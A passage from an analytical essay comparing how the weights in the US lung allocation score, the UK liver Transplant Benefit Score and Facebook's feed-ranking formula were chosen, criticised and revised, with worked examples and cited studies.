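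Distance accounted for 81% of the weight in this analysis, but that share depends on the range of distances compared, which ran from a hospital next door to one 4,415 nautical miles away. If the range stopped at 1,000 miles, the same coefficients would give distance about 48%, and blood type would rise from 5% to 14%. The rates at which one factor trades off against another would not change, but even they are averages, because the earlier rules ignored distance within a zone and treated it as decisive across a boundary. Stewart and colleagues also warn that policymakers may never have intended the values that the analysis found.

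### Eight minutes per person

In the summer of 2020, the network asked the public and people who work in transplantation what the score should value. It used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare goals two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The table shows an invented example of one person's answers about three goals. Each number is how many times as important the row's goal is as the column's.

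| | Children | Urgency | Efficiency | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1 | 2 | 4 | 56% |
| Urgency | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 32% |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 12% |

The person only has to give the three numbers above the diagonal, because those below are their reciprocals. The weights are calculated by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root (2, 1.14 and 0.44), and scaling the results to add up to 100%. This method averages out small inconsistencies like the one here. If children matter twice as much as urgency, and urgency three times as much as efficiency, children should matter six times as much as efficiency, but the person answered four.

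The exercise drew 196 participants, who spent an average of eight minutes on it. According to OPTN (2020), 44% worked at transplant hospitals, 31% were patients and 5% were from the general public. The "patients" included relatives and donors, and only about ten were on the waiting list or had a family member on it. Many lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

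*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) lists the results alongside the committee's own answers and the analysis of the old policy. The last column below adds the weights the board later adopted. All figures are percentages.

| Goal | Old policy | Committee | Public exercise | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
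| Blood type, antibodies and height | 5 (blood type only) | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Age | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Past donation | none | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Efficiency | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

(The committee's column adds up to only 91, so at least one figure in it is probably wrong. The old policy's 4% for age also worked against children under 12 when the donor was an adult.)

The adopted weights are closer to the public's than to the committee's. The committee wanted urgency to count about three times as much as survival, while the public weighted them almost equally, and the final score makes them equal. The score gives people who had donated an organ less priority than either group wanted.

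These figures represent the public only loosely, though. The table weights six groups equally, so the 4% of participants who worked in tissue-matching laboratories counted as much as the 31% who were patients. Each laboratory worker therefore had nearly eight times the influence of each patient.

The exercise also asked people directly how important each goal was, which the British government's guidance on weighting rules out. Someone who rates efficiency as unimportant may be thinking of an extra 100 miles or an extra 2,000. The same problem affected survival. Participants compared urgency with the chance of surviving one year after a transplant, and some objected that one year was too short. The committee later extended the measure to five years, which was probably an improvement, but the public had given its answers about the one-year measure.

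There was little interest in efficiency overall, but staff of the organisations that recover and offer organs rated it higher than any other group did. In written comments, people warned that the new system would make placing lungs slower and more complex. Five years later, this concern became the reason for changing the weights.

### Simulating the waiting list

The committee then tested ten sets of weights on a computer model of past donors and candidates. A team from MIT, including Dimitris Bertsimas, who had worked on Boston's school times, also drew trade-off curves for the committee. One curve showed that deaths fell and journeys grew longer as the weight on efficiency decreased. Most of the fall in deaths came from reducing very high weights, so the committee concentrated on weights of 10, 15 and 20%. Another analysis showed that children gained little from a weight above 20%.

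The results below are for equal weights on urgency and survival.

| | Old policy | 10% efficiency | 15% efficiency | 20% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Recipients who die within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |

All three options prevent far more deaths than the old policy, and the differences between them are small. With 10% of the weight on efficiency, giving urgency twice the weight of survival would have cut waiting-list deaths further, to 231. Miller reports that the committee preferred equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. The evidence for this looks weak, because equal weights mean 29 more deaths on the waiting list but lower the share of recipients who die within two years by only 0.27 percentage points.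 Equal weights would result in fewer total deaths only if the simulation covered more than about 10,700 transplants. The committee also cared about how long a transplanted lung lasts, which two years of data cannot show, so its choice rested partly on judgement.

Anyone could use an online tool to try different weights on sample lists, much as San Francisco's officials explored school schedules. Public comment ran from August to October 2021, and the board approved the policy in December. UNOS's *New policy to allocate donor lungs takes effect* describes the vote as unanimous. The score came into use on 9 March 2023. The time to set, counted from the board's choice of continuous distribution as its framework in December 2018, was four years and three months, the same as for the Colorado River rules. The last 15 months came after the board had approved the weights.

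### A mistake about blood type

Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anyone. Suppose 100 lungs become available, half from type O donors and half from type A donors, and 100 type O patients and 100 otherwise similar type A patients are waiting. If type O lungs go to type O patients first, each group gets 50 lungs. If the ranking ignores who else could use a lung, type A patients also get half of the type O lungs, so they receive 75 lungs and type O patients receive 25.

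The old categories gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor, but the new score dropped this rule. OPTN (2023) explained to its board that the new scale instead reflected how likely a patient was to find a compatible donor. Type O patients can use about half of all donors, which earns them only about 0.45 of the 5 points on the curve the committee chose. The curve did not account for competition for those donors.

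The 5% weight had looked safe because simulations suggested that it would do most of what was possible to equalise access, and because the analysis of the old policy had also found a weight of about 5% for blood type. But the two weights had very different effects. In the old policy, sharing the donor's blood type had offset 50 points of medical need. In the new one, 0.45 points offset about two days of expected life for the most urgent patients.

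Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the network found the problem through routine monitoring. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025) traces the correction to the report on the first three months. The network published a proposed fix on 24 August 2023 and took comments for two weeks, and the board approved it on 22 September. Five days later, according to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), type O patients began to receive the full 5 points, type B about 2.2, type A 0.3 and type AB none. The weight stayed at 5%, and only the rating scale changed.

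The revision therefore took about five weeks from the published proposal, or less than four months from the end of the period in which the fault appeared. In a comment on the 2020 exercise, a company that makes machines for preserving donor lungs had predicted that the next revision would take five to seven years. The correction was quick partly because the network had decided in advance to compare access by blood type, and because everybody already agreed that access should be equal. One committee member still worried that the fix would give type O patients too many points, and the others agreed that monitoring would show whether it did (OPTN, 2023).

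Transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the first three months after the correction, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*. Deaths on the waiting list stayed level or fell for every blood type. These are before-and-after comparisons over a short period, so they don't show whether the correction caused the changes. The correction seems not to have been enough, because by 2025 the committee was proposing further help for type O patients.

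*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, finds that early national analyses show higher transplant rates and lower mortality on the waiting list. The simulations had also predicted fewer deaths, but with a lower transplant rate (1.60 per patient-year, down from 1.77), because patients who could safely wait would wait longer. Every hospital switched on the same day, so no group stayed on the old rules for comparison. The simulations also underestimated how far lungs would travel. They predicted a median of 353 nautical miles, but lungs travelled 379 under the first version of the score and 417 after the correction, compared with 193 under the old policy.

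### An emergency that took until May

Longer lists of distant hospitals make more work for the people who place organs. In October 2025, HRSA reported that since the new score came in, organisations had been offering more lungs out of sequence, skipping patients at the top of the list.

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports the board's argument that shorter distances and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the order easier to follow, so fewer people would depart from it. The board also thought that skipping might be hiding the effect of the blood type correction, and it postponed further help for type O patients until it had dealt with this. The argument is serious because, if staff often ignore the ranking, patients do not get the priorities that the committee spent years choosing, and nobody can tell whether a new weight has worked.

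The board asked the lung committee in October for options. The committee met on 20 November, the same day as the board's vote. By then, as the minutes in OPTN (2025) show, out-of-sequence offers had fallen sharply, almost to their level before the new score. Board members doubted that this would last once people felt less closely watched. They also discussed what the lung decision would mean for restarting work on similar scores for other organs. The network had planned to introduce these scores for all other organs, with kidneys and pancreases next, but had paused that work.

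There had been little time for modelling, but the results suggested that waiting-list deaths would rise if the weight on efficiency went above 15%. A weight of 15% with a new distance scale would shorten journeys and avoid most of the harm to children and type O patients, though short patients would remain vulnerable. Every committee member was uncomfortable with making a change at that point, but the committee voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that this combination was the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. The board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the weight and the distance scale as an emergency action.

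The emergency procedure let the board skip public comment before the vote, but the change did not take effect until 7 May 2026, more than five months later. The board could have consulted people in that time without delaying the change, since the blood type correction had taken only five weeks, including a two-week comment period. The revision took about seven months from HRSA's report in October.

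### How the new score changes the order

Raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% multiplies efficiency points by 1.5 and all other points by 85/90. Suppose candidate X has 3 points for efficiency and 40 for everything else, while candidate Y has 6.5 and 36. X leads by 43 to 42.5. After the reweighting, X has 4.5 + 37.8 = 42.3 and Y has 9.75 + 34 = 43.75, so Y moves ahead.

This calculation leaves out the new distance scale. On the old scales, 3 points correspond to about 2,360 nautical miles and 6.5 points to about 1,220. The new scale gives few points to anyone beyond 1,000 miles, so X and Y get about 2.5 and 3.6. The table shows their totals alongside those of V, who has 40 other points and is 900 miles from the donor, and W, who has 36 and is 300 miles away.

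| | X | Y | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 47.4 | 44.6 |
| New weights, old distance scales | 42.3 | 43.8 | 48.9 | 46.9 |
| New weights and new distance scale | 40.3 | 37.6 | 43.0 | 46.9 |

Under the current rules, X still ranks above Y, but W now ranks above V. The new weights alone would not have put W ahead. The new scale is almost flat from 100 to 400 miles, then drops steeply up to 1,000. The difference between 300 and 900 miles used to be worth 1.1 points. The new weights alone would have raised it to 1.7, and the new scale raises it further to 7.6.

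The move from 10% to 15% therefore understates how much changed. A candidate now loses 9 points between 400 and 1,000 miles. For the most urgent patients, that equals the difference between having no days left and having 52. Before May 2026, the same 600 miles offset about six days. Patients could have judged an exchange rate between miles and days much more easily than a percentage, and the board could have asked them about it directly.

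### The patients' case

The Lung Transplant Foundation and 17 other patient organisations objected to both the change and the procedure behind it. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also opposed the change, saying that the board had shown neither that a problem existed nor that this remedy would work. It feared that greater reliance on distance would hurt patients with type O blood and those with many antibodies.

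The foundation says that the expert committee unanimously opposed the change. This leaves out the committee's conditional vote, but it is more accurate than calling the change the committee's recommendation. The foundation's complaint about the missing consultation is better supported. A recipient from Washington State wrote in the public comments that she had waited two years for a transplant, partly because she needed small lungs. The board's modelling had identified short patients as the group most at risk.

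The earlier simulations suggest that the harm may be modest overall. They produced 269 waiting-list deaths with 15% of the weight on efficiency and 260 with 10%. But they used the old distance scales and took the extra weight only from urgency and survival. The 2025 change also reduces the points given to children, type O patients and others who are hard to match, so the earlier figures cannot show how these groups will fare.

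The benefit is uncertain too. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, its page inviting comments, acknowledges that the change will not stop all out-of-sequence offers. The network plans to give the committee monthly figures and a detailed report every three months, with separate results by blood type, height and age. These should reveal any harm to patients fairly quickly, but it will be harder to tell whether the new weights made people follow the list, since they were already following it more closely before May.

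HRSA accepted comments until 3 July, eight weeks after the change took effect (HRSA, 2026). By then, the foundation had helped nearly 350 people send objections, more people than took part in the 2020 exercise. Many of the objections had the same wording. The board is due to vote again after reviewing the comments but does not seem to have done so yet. Unless it adopts or replaces the change, the old weights and distance scales will return in May 2027.

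## Donor livers in the United Kingdom

The British score for donor livers predicts how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one. Few people object to this aim. The American lung score adds up nine components, so people who dislike its results can argue about the weights, but the British score has no such weights to consult the public on. The argument is mostly about the technical choice to stop counting after five years.

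### Need, utility or benefit

Before 2018, a donated liver normally went to the transplant centre for the area where the donor died, and doctors there chose a patient according to need. In November 2013, a working group for NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, began to compare alternatives. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

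The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals that were available for allocating livers. A system based on need offers the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it. One based on utility offers it to the patient who would live longest with it, and one based on benefit offers it to the patient whose life it would extend the most. Suppose patient P would live 1 year without the liver and 6 years with it, Q would live 4 years without it and 10 with it, and R would live 2 years without it and 9 with it. A system based on need would select P, one based on utility would select Q, and one based on benefit would select R, who would gain 7 years.

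*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how the scheme's designers tested these goals. They used past records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who in a separate group of patients would have received livers if patients were ranked by the first model, the second, or the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference gave the best results on deaths and years of life.

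The working group recommended the scheme in November 2014, and it began on 20 March 2018. Setting the objective took four years and four months in total, most of it after the recommendation.

### How the ranking works

The difference is called the Transplant Benefit Score. A computer calculates it again for each available liver, using 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood sodium and the size of any tumour, and 6 about the donor, such as age and diabetes. (Other accounts count 21 and 7, perhaps because they describe an earlier version.) The patient's weight must be within 20 kg of the donor's, and there are rules about blood type. The calculation is almost instant, and a hospital then has 45 minutes to respond to an offer.

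Patients with sudden liver failure, and some others, come before those the score ranks. The score covers only donors who died after brain death. If a donor's heart stopped first, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 2,389 of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors by September 2025 were allocated through the score's list.

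Some patients have conditions such as unbearable itching, which can ruin a life without threatening to end it soon. They would rank low in a comparison of predicted survival, so the computer randomly selects 10% of the livers that reach this stage and assigns them to a separate list ordered mainly by waiting time. The percentage reflects these patients' share of new registrations. This approach avoids having to decide how many days of life relief from itching is worth, but it still depends on a judgement that a proportional share is fair.

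### What happens after five years

The score counts the days a patient can expect to live within the next five years, with and without the liver. If a patient has a 90% chance of being alive on a given day, that day counts as 0.9. Days after the fifth year count as zero.

Suppose a 65-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one, while a 30-year-old would live 3 years without and 35 with. The table shows how much each would gain if the score used different limits. (The lifespans are invented, and certain for simplicity.)

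| Years counted | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 14 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 11 | 17 |
| Whole lifetime | 11 | 32 |

The younger patient would gain nearly three times as much from a transplant over a lifetime, but under the five-year limit the older patient scores twice as high and gets the liver. A ten-year limit would not change the order, because both patients would still be alive after ten years if they had transplants. The younger patient moves ahead only if the score counts more than 14 years.

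The limit also weakens the role of benefit in choosing between patients of the same age. P, Q and R from the earlier example now gain 4, 1 and 3 years, so the liver goes to P, whom a system based on need would also have chosen. This is likely to happen often, because the British Liver Trust says everyone on the list is expected to live at least five years after a transplant. This admission rule already removes most of the variation that the second half of the calculation was meant to measure.

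In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make the same point with real predictions. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival over those five years is around 4.5 years for most groups. The formula subtracts each patient's expected survival without a transplant from this nearly constant number, so it mostly ranks patients by need, although its designers had agreed to maximise benefit.

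The score's designers chose a five-year limit because their follow-up data went no further. That is understandable, but it made a decision about how much to value life beyond five years look like a matter of record-keeping. The section of the official policy that defines the score lists all 22 inputs but doesn't mention the limit, which matters more than most of them.

### Equally ill, but scored differently

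A modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* (2024), which seven patient groups quote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), measured the effect of age. The researchers took records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, combined them with synthetic data, and calculated the scores. UKELD, in the first row below, is an older measure of liver disease severity. The other figures are in days, and five years is 1,826 days.

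| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the earlier measure, but the older patients' typical score was nearly twice that of the younger patients. Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days, compared with 26 days for predicted survival with a transplant.

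The five-year limit explains why the younger group gets no credit for its longer future, but not why the model predicts that younger people will survive more than three times as long without a liver. Some of that difference is surely real, since older people are frailer, but the study warns of biases in the waiting-list data. One likely source is that patients leave the list when they receive a liver. If doctors used to give livers quickly to very sick young people, the records would contain little information about how long such people survive without one, and extending the five-year limit would not correct this.

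Some patients over 60 could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to do the same. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough however ill they were. The Edinburgh results suggest that this is a slight overstatement.

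### Fewer deaths on the list

Good evidence also supports the scheme. Allen and colleagues compared the two years after the change with the period before it, and found the results the working group had been asked to aim for. Deaths on the waiting list fell, survival measured from joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant was no worse.

The score's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine, because Britain moved from regional to national offering on the same day. That change would have helped very sick patients in regions with few donors under almost any ranking. The later figures are also more mixed. Depending on the period, 6% to 12% of patients who joined the waiting list after the change died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10% to 11% before. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. Survival one year after a transplant has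 not changed significantly.

Even if the score caused the whole fall in deaths, the critics could still be right about age. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger patients join the list, with the same lifetime gains as the 65-year-old and the 30-year-old above. Under the old rules, 15 older and 5 younger patients die waiting. Under the new rules, 9 older and 8 younger patients die. Deaths fall from 20 to 17, but the years of life lost rise from 325 to 355, because each younger patient who dies loses 32 years and each older patient loses 11. These numbers are invented, but a count of deaths over two years could not rule out a similar pattern.

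People also disagree about fairness. According to the 2024 study, after 2018 livers moved from younger to older patients and death rates on the list evened out across ages. Someone who thinks everyone on the list should face the same risk of dying would call that progress, but someone who thinks a 30-year-old has a stronger claim, having had less life so far, would not. Better predictions cannot settle this disagreement, and neither can a longer time horizon, which would favour the second view.

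### Cancer patients who seemed to live longer

A separate fault, in the score's predictions for people with liver cancer, was easier to recognise. Attia, Rowe and Harrison criticised these predictions in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023). Narayanan and colleagues explain that the score predicted a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. That lowered the cancer patient's priority, and for the first three years people with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

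The designers used separate models for patients with and without cancer. Each model might predict well for its own group, since people with cancer often join the list while their livers still work fairly well. But the ranking compares scores across the groups, and neither model was built to estimate how cancer affects a given patient. Anyone checking the models one at a time could easily miss this problem.

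According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, a published reply to the letter argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. This is a reasonable case for making some of them wait, but it does not make the prediction for two otherwise identical patients any more plausible.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the scheme began and almost five months before the letter appeared. The patient groups credit the scheme's own monitoring for the update, but in April 2025 they were still asking whether the update had worked.

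The update was also a chance to reconsider the five-year limit. The NHS Blood and Transplant paper on its methods describes records extracted in April 2021 of transplants between 2006 and 2016. By then, the earliest recipients could have been followed for more than ten years, but the limit remained five years.

### Who could object

A patient group described the problem in a 2015 official consultation, three years before the score came into use. It said a five-year cap underestimated the years younger people would gain, and that long waits damaged their careers and chances of having a family. If that counts as the first public sign, the time to revise is already more than ten years.

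The organisation has corrected other faults much faster. In September 2019, an untested software change affected which patients appeared in the rankings, and staff removed it after eight days. In May 2023, less than eight months after the model update, they set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer. Neither correction required anyone to reconsider the scheme's aims.

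Individual patients had very little to work with. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2023 on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who discovered the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked for an explanation, she was repeatedly told that she would not understand. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal against it. (A national panel hears appeals about joining the list, but its approval brings no priority.)

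She learned how the score treated age from a web calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the letter. A patient can use a calculator to change only the age and see how the score changes, without understanding the equations. Allen and colleagues list greater transparency among the scheme's objectives, but the scheme has a poor record on transparency.

Doctors could get round the problem only by using the livers that centres allocate themselves. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, calls these livers a "lifeline" for some of its members. In *NLOS*, its reply to the official review, the charity asks centres to keep the freedom to allocate them until a new system has proved fair.

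### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant consulted patients and professionals for the review and circulated draft recommendations in September 2025. According to PSC Support, the draft called for a simpler score based on need that would include quality of life and other clinical factors. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed an appeals process for patients and a tool for the public to calculate scores.

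The present score mostly ranks patients by need, and a score explicitly based on need would make that clear. If the new score left out age, a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same test results would rank equally, which is closer to practice in the United States and much of Europe. But it would also ignore the extra decades the younger patient could gain, so it would abandon the aim of maximising years of life instead of fixing the calculation. If older patients do die sooner at the same level of illness, more of them would probably die waiting.

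Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter. Implementation may be slow, since PSC Support says the review found that some changes agreed earlier had still not been made more than five years later. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the system in use.

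## Ranking posts on Facebook

Facebook took little more than a month to choose the weights for a formula that orders what billions of people read, whereas Britain's liver score took more than four years to set. The official policy lists the liver score's inputs, but outsiders learned Facebook's weights only in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents.

### How a feed ranks posts

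Most Facebook users have more posts waiting than they will ever read. For each post, the company's models predict how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, commenting or sharing. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest scores first. According to engineers at Facebook (2021), it scores in real time more than 1,000 posts per user per day for over 2 billion people, a total of more than two trillion a day.

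In early 2018, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. The table illustrates these weights with invented predictions for two posts.

| | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.60 |
| An angry political article | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1.15 |

The photo scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the article scores 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.15, so the article ranks first, although the user is about twice as likely to respond to the photo in some way. If the other weights stay the same, the article ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than 2.5 likes.

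The formula uses engagement (clicks, likes, comments and shares) as a proxy for what people value. A comment earns 30 points whether someone is congratulating a friend or insulting them.

### Choosing the weights in a month

Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less in 2017, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. In November the News Feed team adopted a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The team settled the weights in just over a month, according to an internal note of 21 December cited by Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company announced the change on 11 January 2018, so setting the new objective took about two months.

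In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would favour posts that inspired "back-and-forth discussion", especially between friends and family. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than talking to people, and he expected users to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that, according to internal memos, Facebook also made the change because engagement was falling. The two motives are compatible, and an employee in a training video gave both, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

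To set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about whether the interaction was a like or a comment. The company also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting rather than what they found meaningful. For example, many users said they placed little value on reshares of their posts, but a reshare without text still counted as much as five likes, and one with a few words added counted as much as 30 likes.

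Facebook turned the survey's main finding into a set of multipliers. It halved the points for interactions between members of the same group and multiplied the points for interactions between strangers by 0.3. If all the expected responses to the political article involved strangers, its score would fall to about 0.35 and the holiday photo would move back to the top. But if a friend reshares the article and the user's other friends start arguing in the comments, most of that reduction presumably disappears.

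Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the surveys looked limited, because the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had led to MSI and that the company had tested three versions on some users before the launch. She also said MSI was not a "sea change", since likes, comments and shares had already counted.

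### What the formula rewarded

The first warning came in the summer of 2018, when a survey by Facebook's data scientists found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking the post or arguing about race.

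Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November a Facebook researcher found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, for BuzzFeed and across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

The people writing posts also adapted. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80% because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and politicians may have an interest in blaming an algorithm. Still, parties in several countries made similar complaints, and Goodhart's law would predict this effect when people write posts to score well and the optimiser also selects for high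 scores.

One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", made this worse by giving a post credit for the comments and shares it was likely to collect as people reshared it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the user will reshare the political article, and that each reshare leads to ten substantial comments further down the chain, worth 30 points each. That would add 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points, about five times the article's original score. People at the far end of the chain may have no connection with the post's author.

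*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook tried to push harmful posts down the feed with a system that could halve the score of a post it judged to be bad. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts scored as much as a billion and would still come first after their scores were halved. A constraint that kept harmful posts out of the top of the feed would have worked whatever their score.

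### How the weights changed

Facebook revised the weights on emoji reactions several times. The table gives them in likes.

| | "Love" and "sad" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Anger was the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes. But they were much more common on posts containing misinformation, abuse and low-quality news, so the extra points went disproportionately to those posts.

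In July 2019, staff began circulating a proposal to reduce the weight on several reactions, including "angry", to 1 or 0. At the last minute, the company dropped a plan to do this worldwide. Some employees had defended anger as a "core human emotion", and one pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. These are reasonable arguments about politics, but it is odd that a company's ranking staff had to settle them. When a team chose between weights of 0 and 0.5 in July 2020, it asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

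After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and the company's data scientists found no effect on users' activity. Other weights in the formula probably mattered more. If a comment still counted for 30 points, the article in the example would rank above the photo even with no points for anger, with a score of 0.95 against about 0.54.

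The weight on reshares was harder to change. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", posts from people the viewer neither follows nor knows. In spring 2020, the company removed the downstream part of the score for civic and health posts. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending this change, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but by her account he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore using MSI, the measure under suspicion, to decide whether to correct it. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood of comments and shares on political posts.

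Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2019 report that found divisive topics rising and angry reactions dominating many pages. If that was the first public sign of the problem, Facebook took another 9 to 20 months to cut the weight on angry reactions to zero. By then, the company's internal warnings about outrage were about two years old.

Facebook acted faster when the formula reduced its number of users. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. About five months later, by the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video.

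Facebook's head of global affairs objected to this kind of story in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), which accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and said that some ideas from researchers involve trade-offs that are worse than the proposed fix. This is surely true of some ideas, but Clegg did not discuss the weights, and the trade-off in Stepanov's memo was with the engagement measure itself. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, made the stronger point that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Leaked memos cannot show how much the ranking added to those divisions.

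### Three experiments

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment conducted with Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 American election. The researchers replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The samples included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

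Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. The chronological feeds had no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* adds that another experiment in the same collaboration, which reduced reshared posts, did not change political attitudes either.

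Facebook cut the weight on anger to zero that September, so the study mostly compared chronological feeds with the corrected formula. It provides much less evidence about the weights used in 2018.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied whether people want the posts that engagement ranking shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X. For each person they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed (the chronological feed), mixed them together, and asked the person about each one. The results below are in standard deviations, which measure how much the tweets in the chronological feed vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

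| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Ranking by engagement matches what people say they want slightly better than chance, but for politics it does worse than showing the newest tweets.

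One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then keeping the top ten. The feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A better survey would not have solved this, since people may sincerely prefer to read abuse of their opponents. The feed improved when the researchers broke ties between tweets with the same score by favouring the less hostile one, which amounts to adding a second goal that users had not asked for.

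The third experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), tested a goal of that kind. It used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

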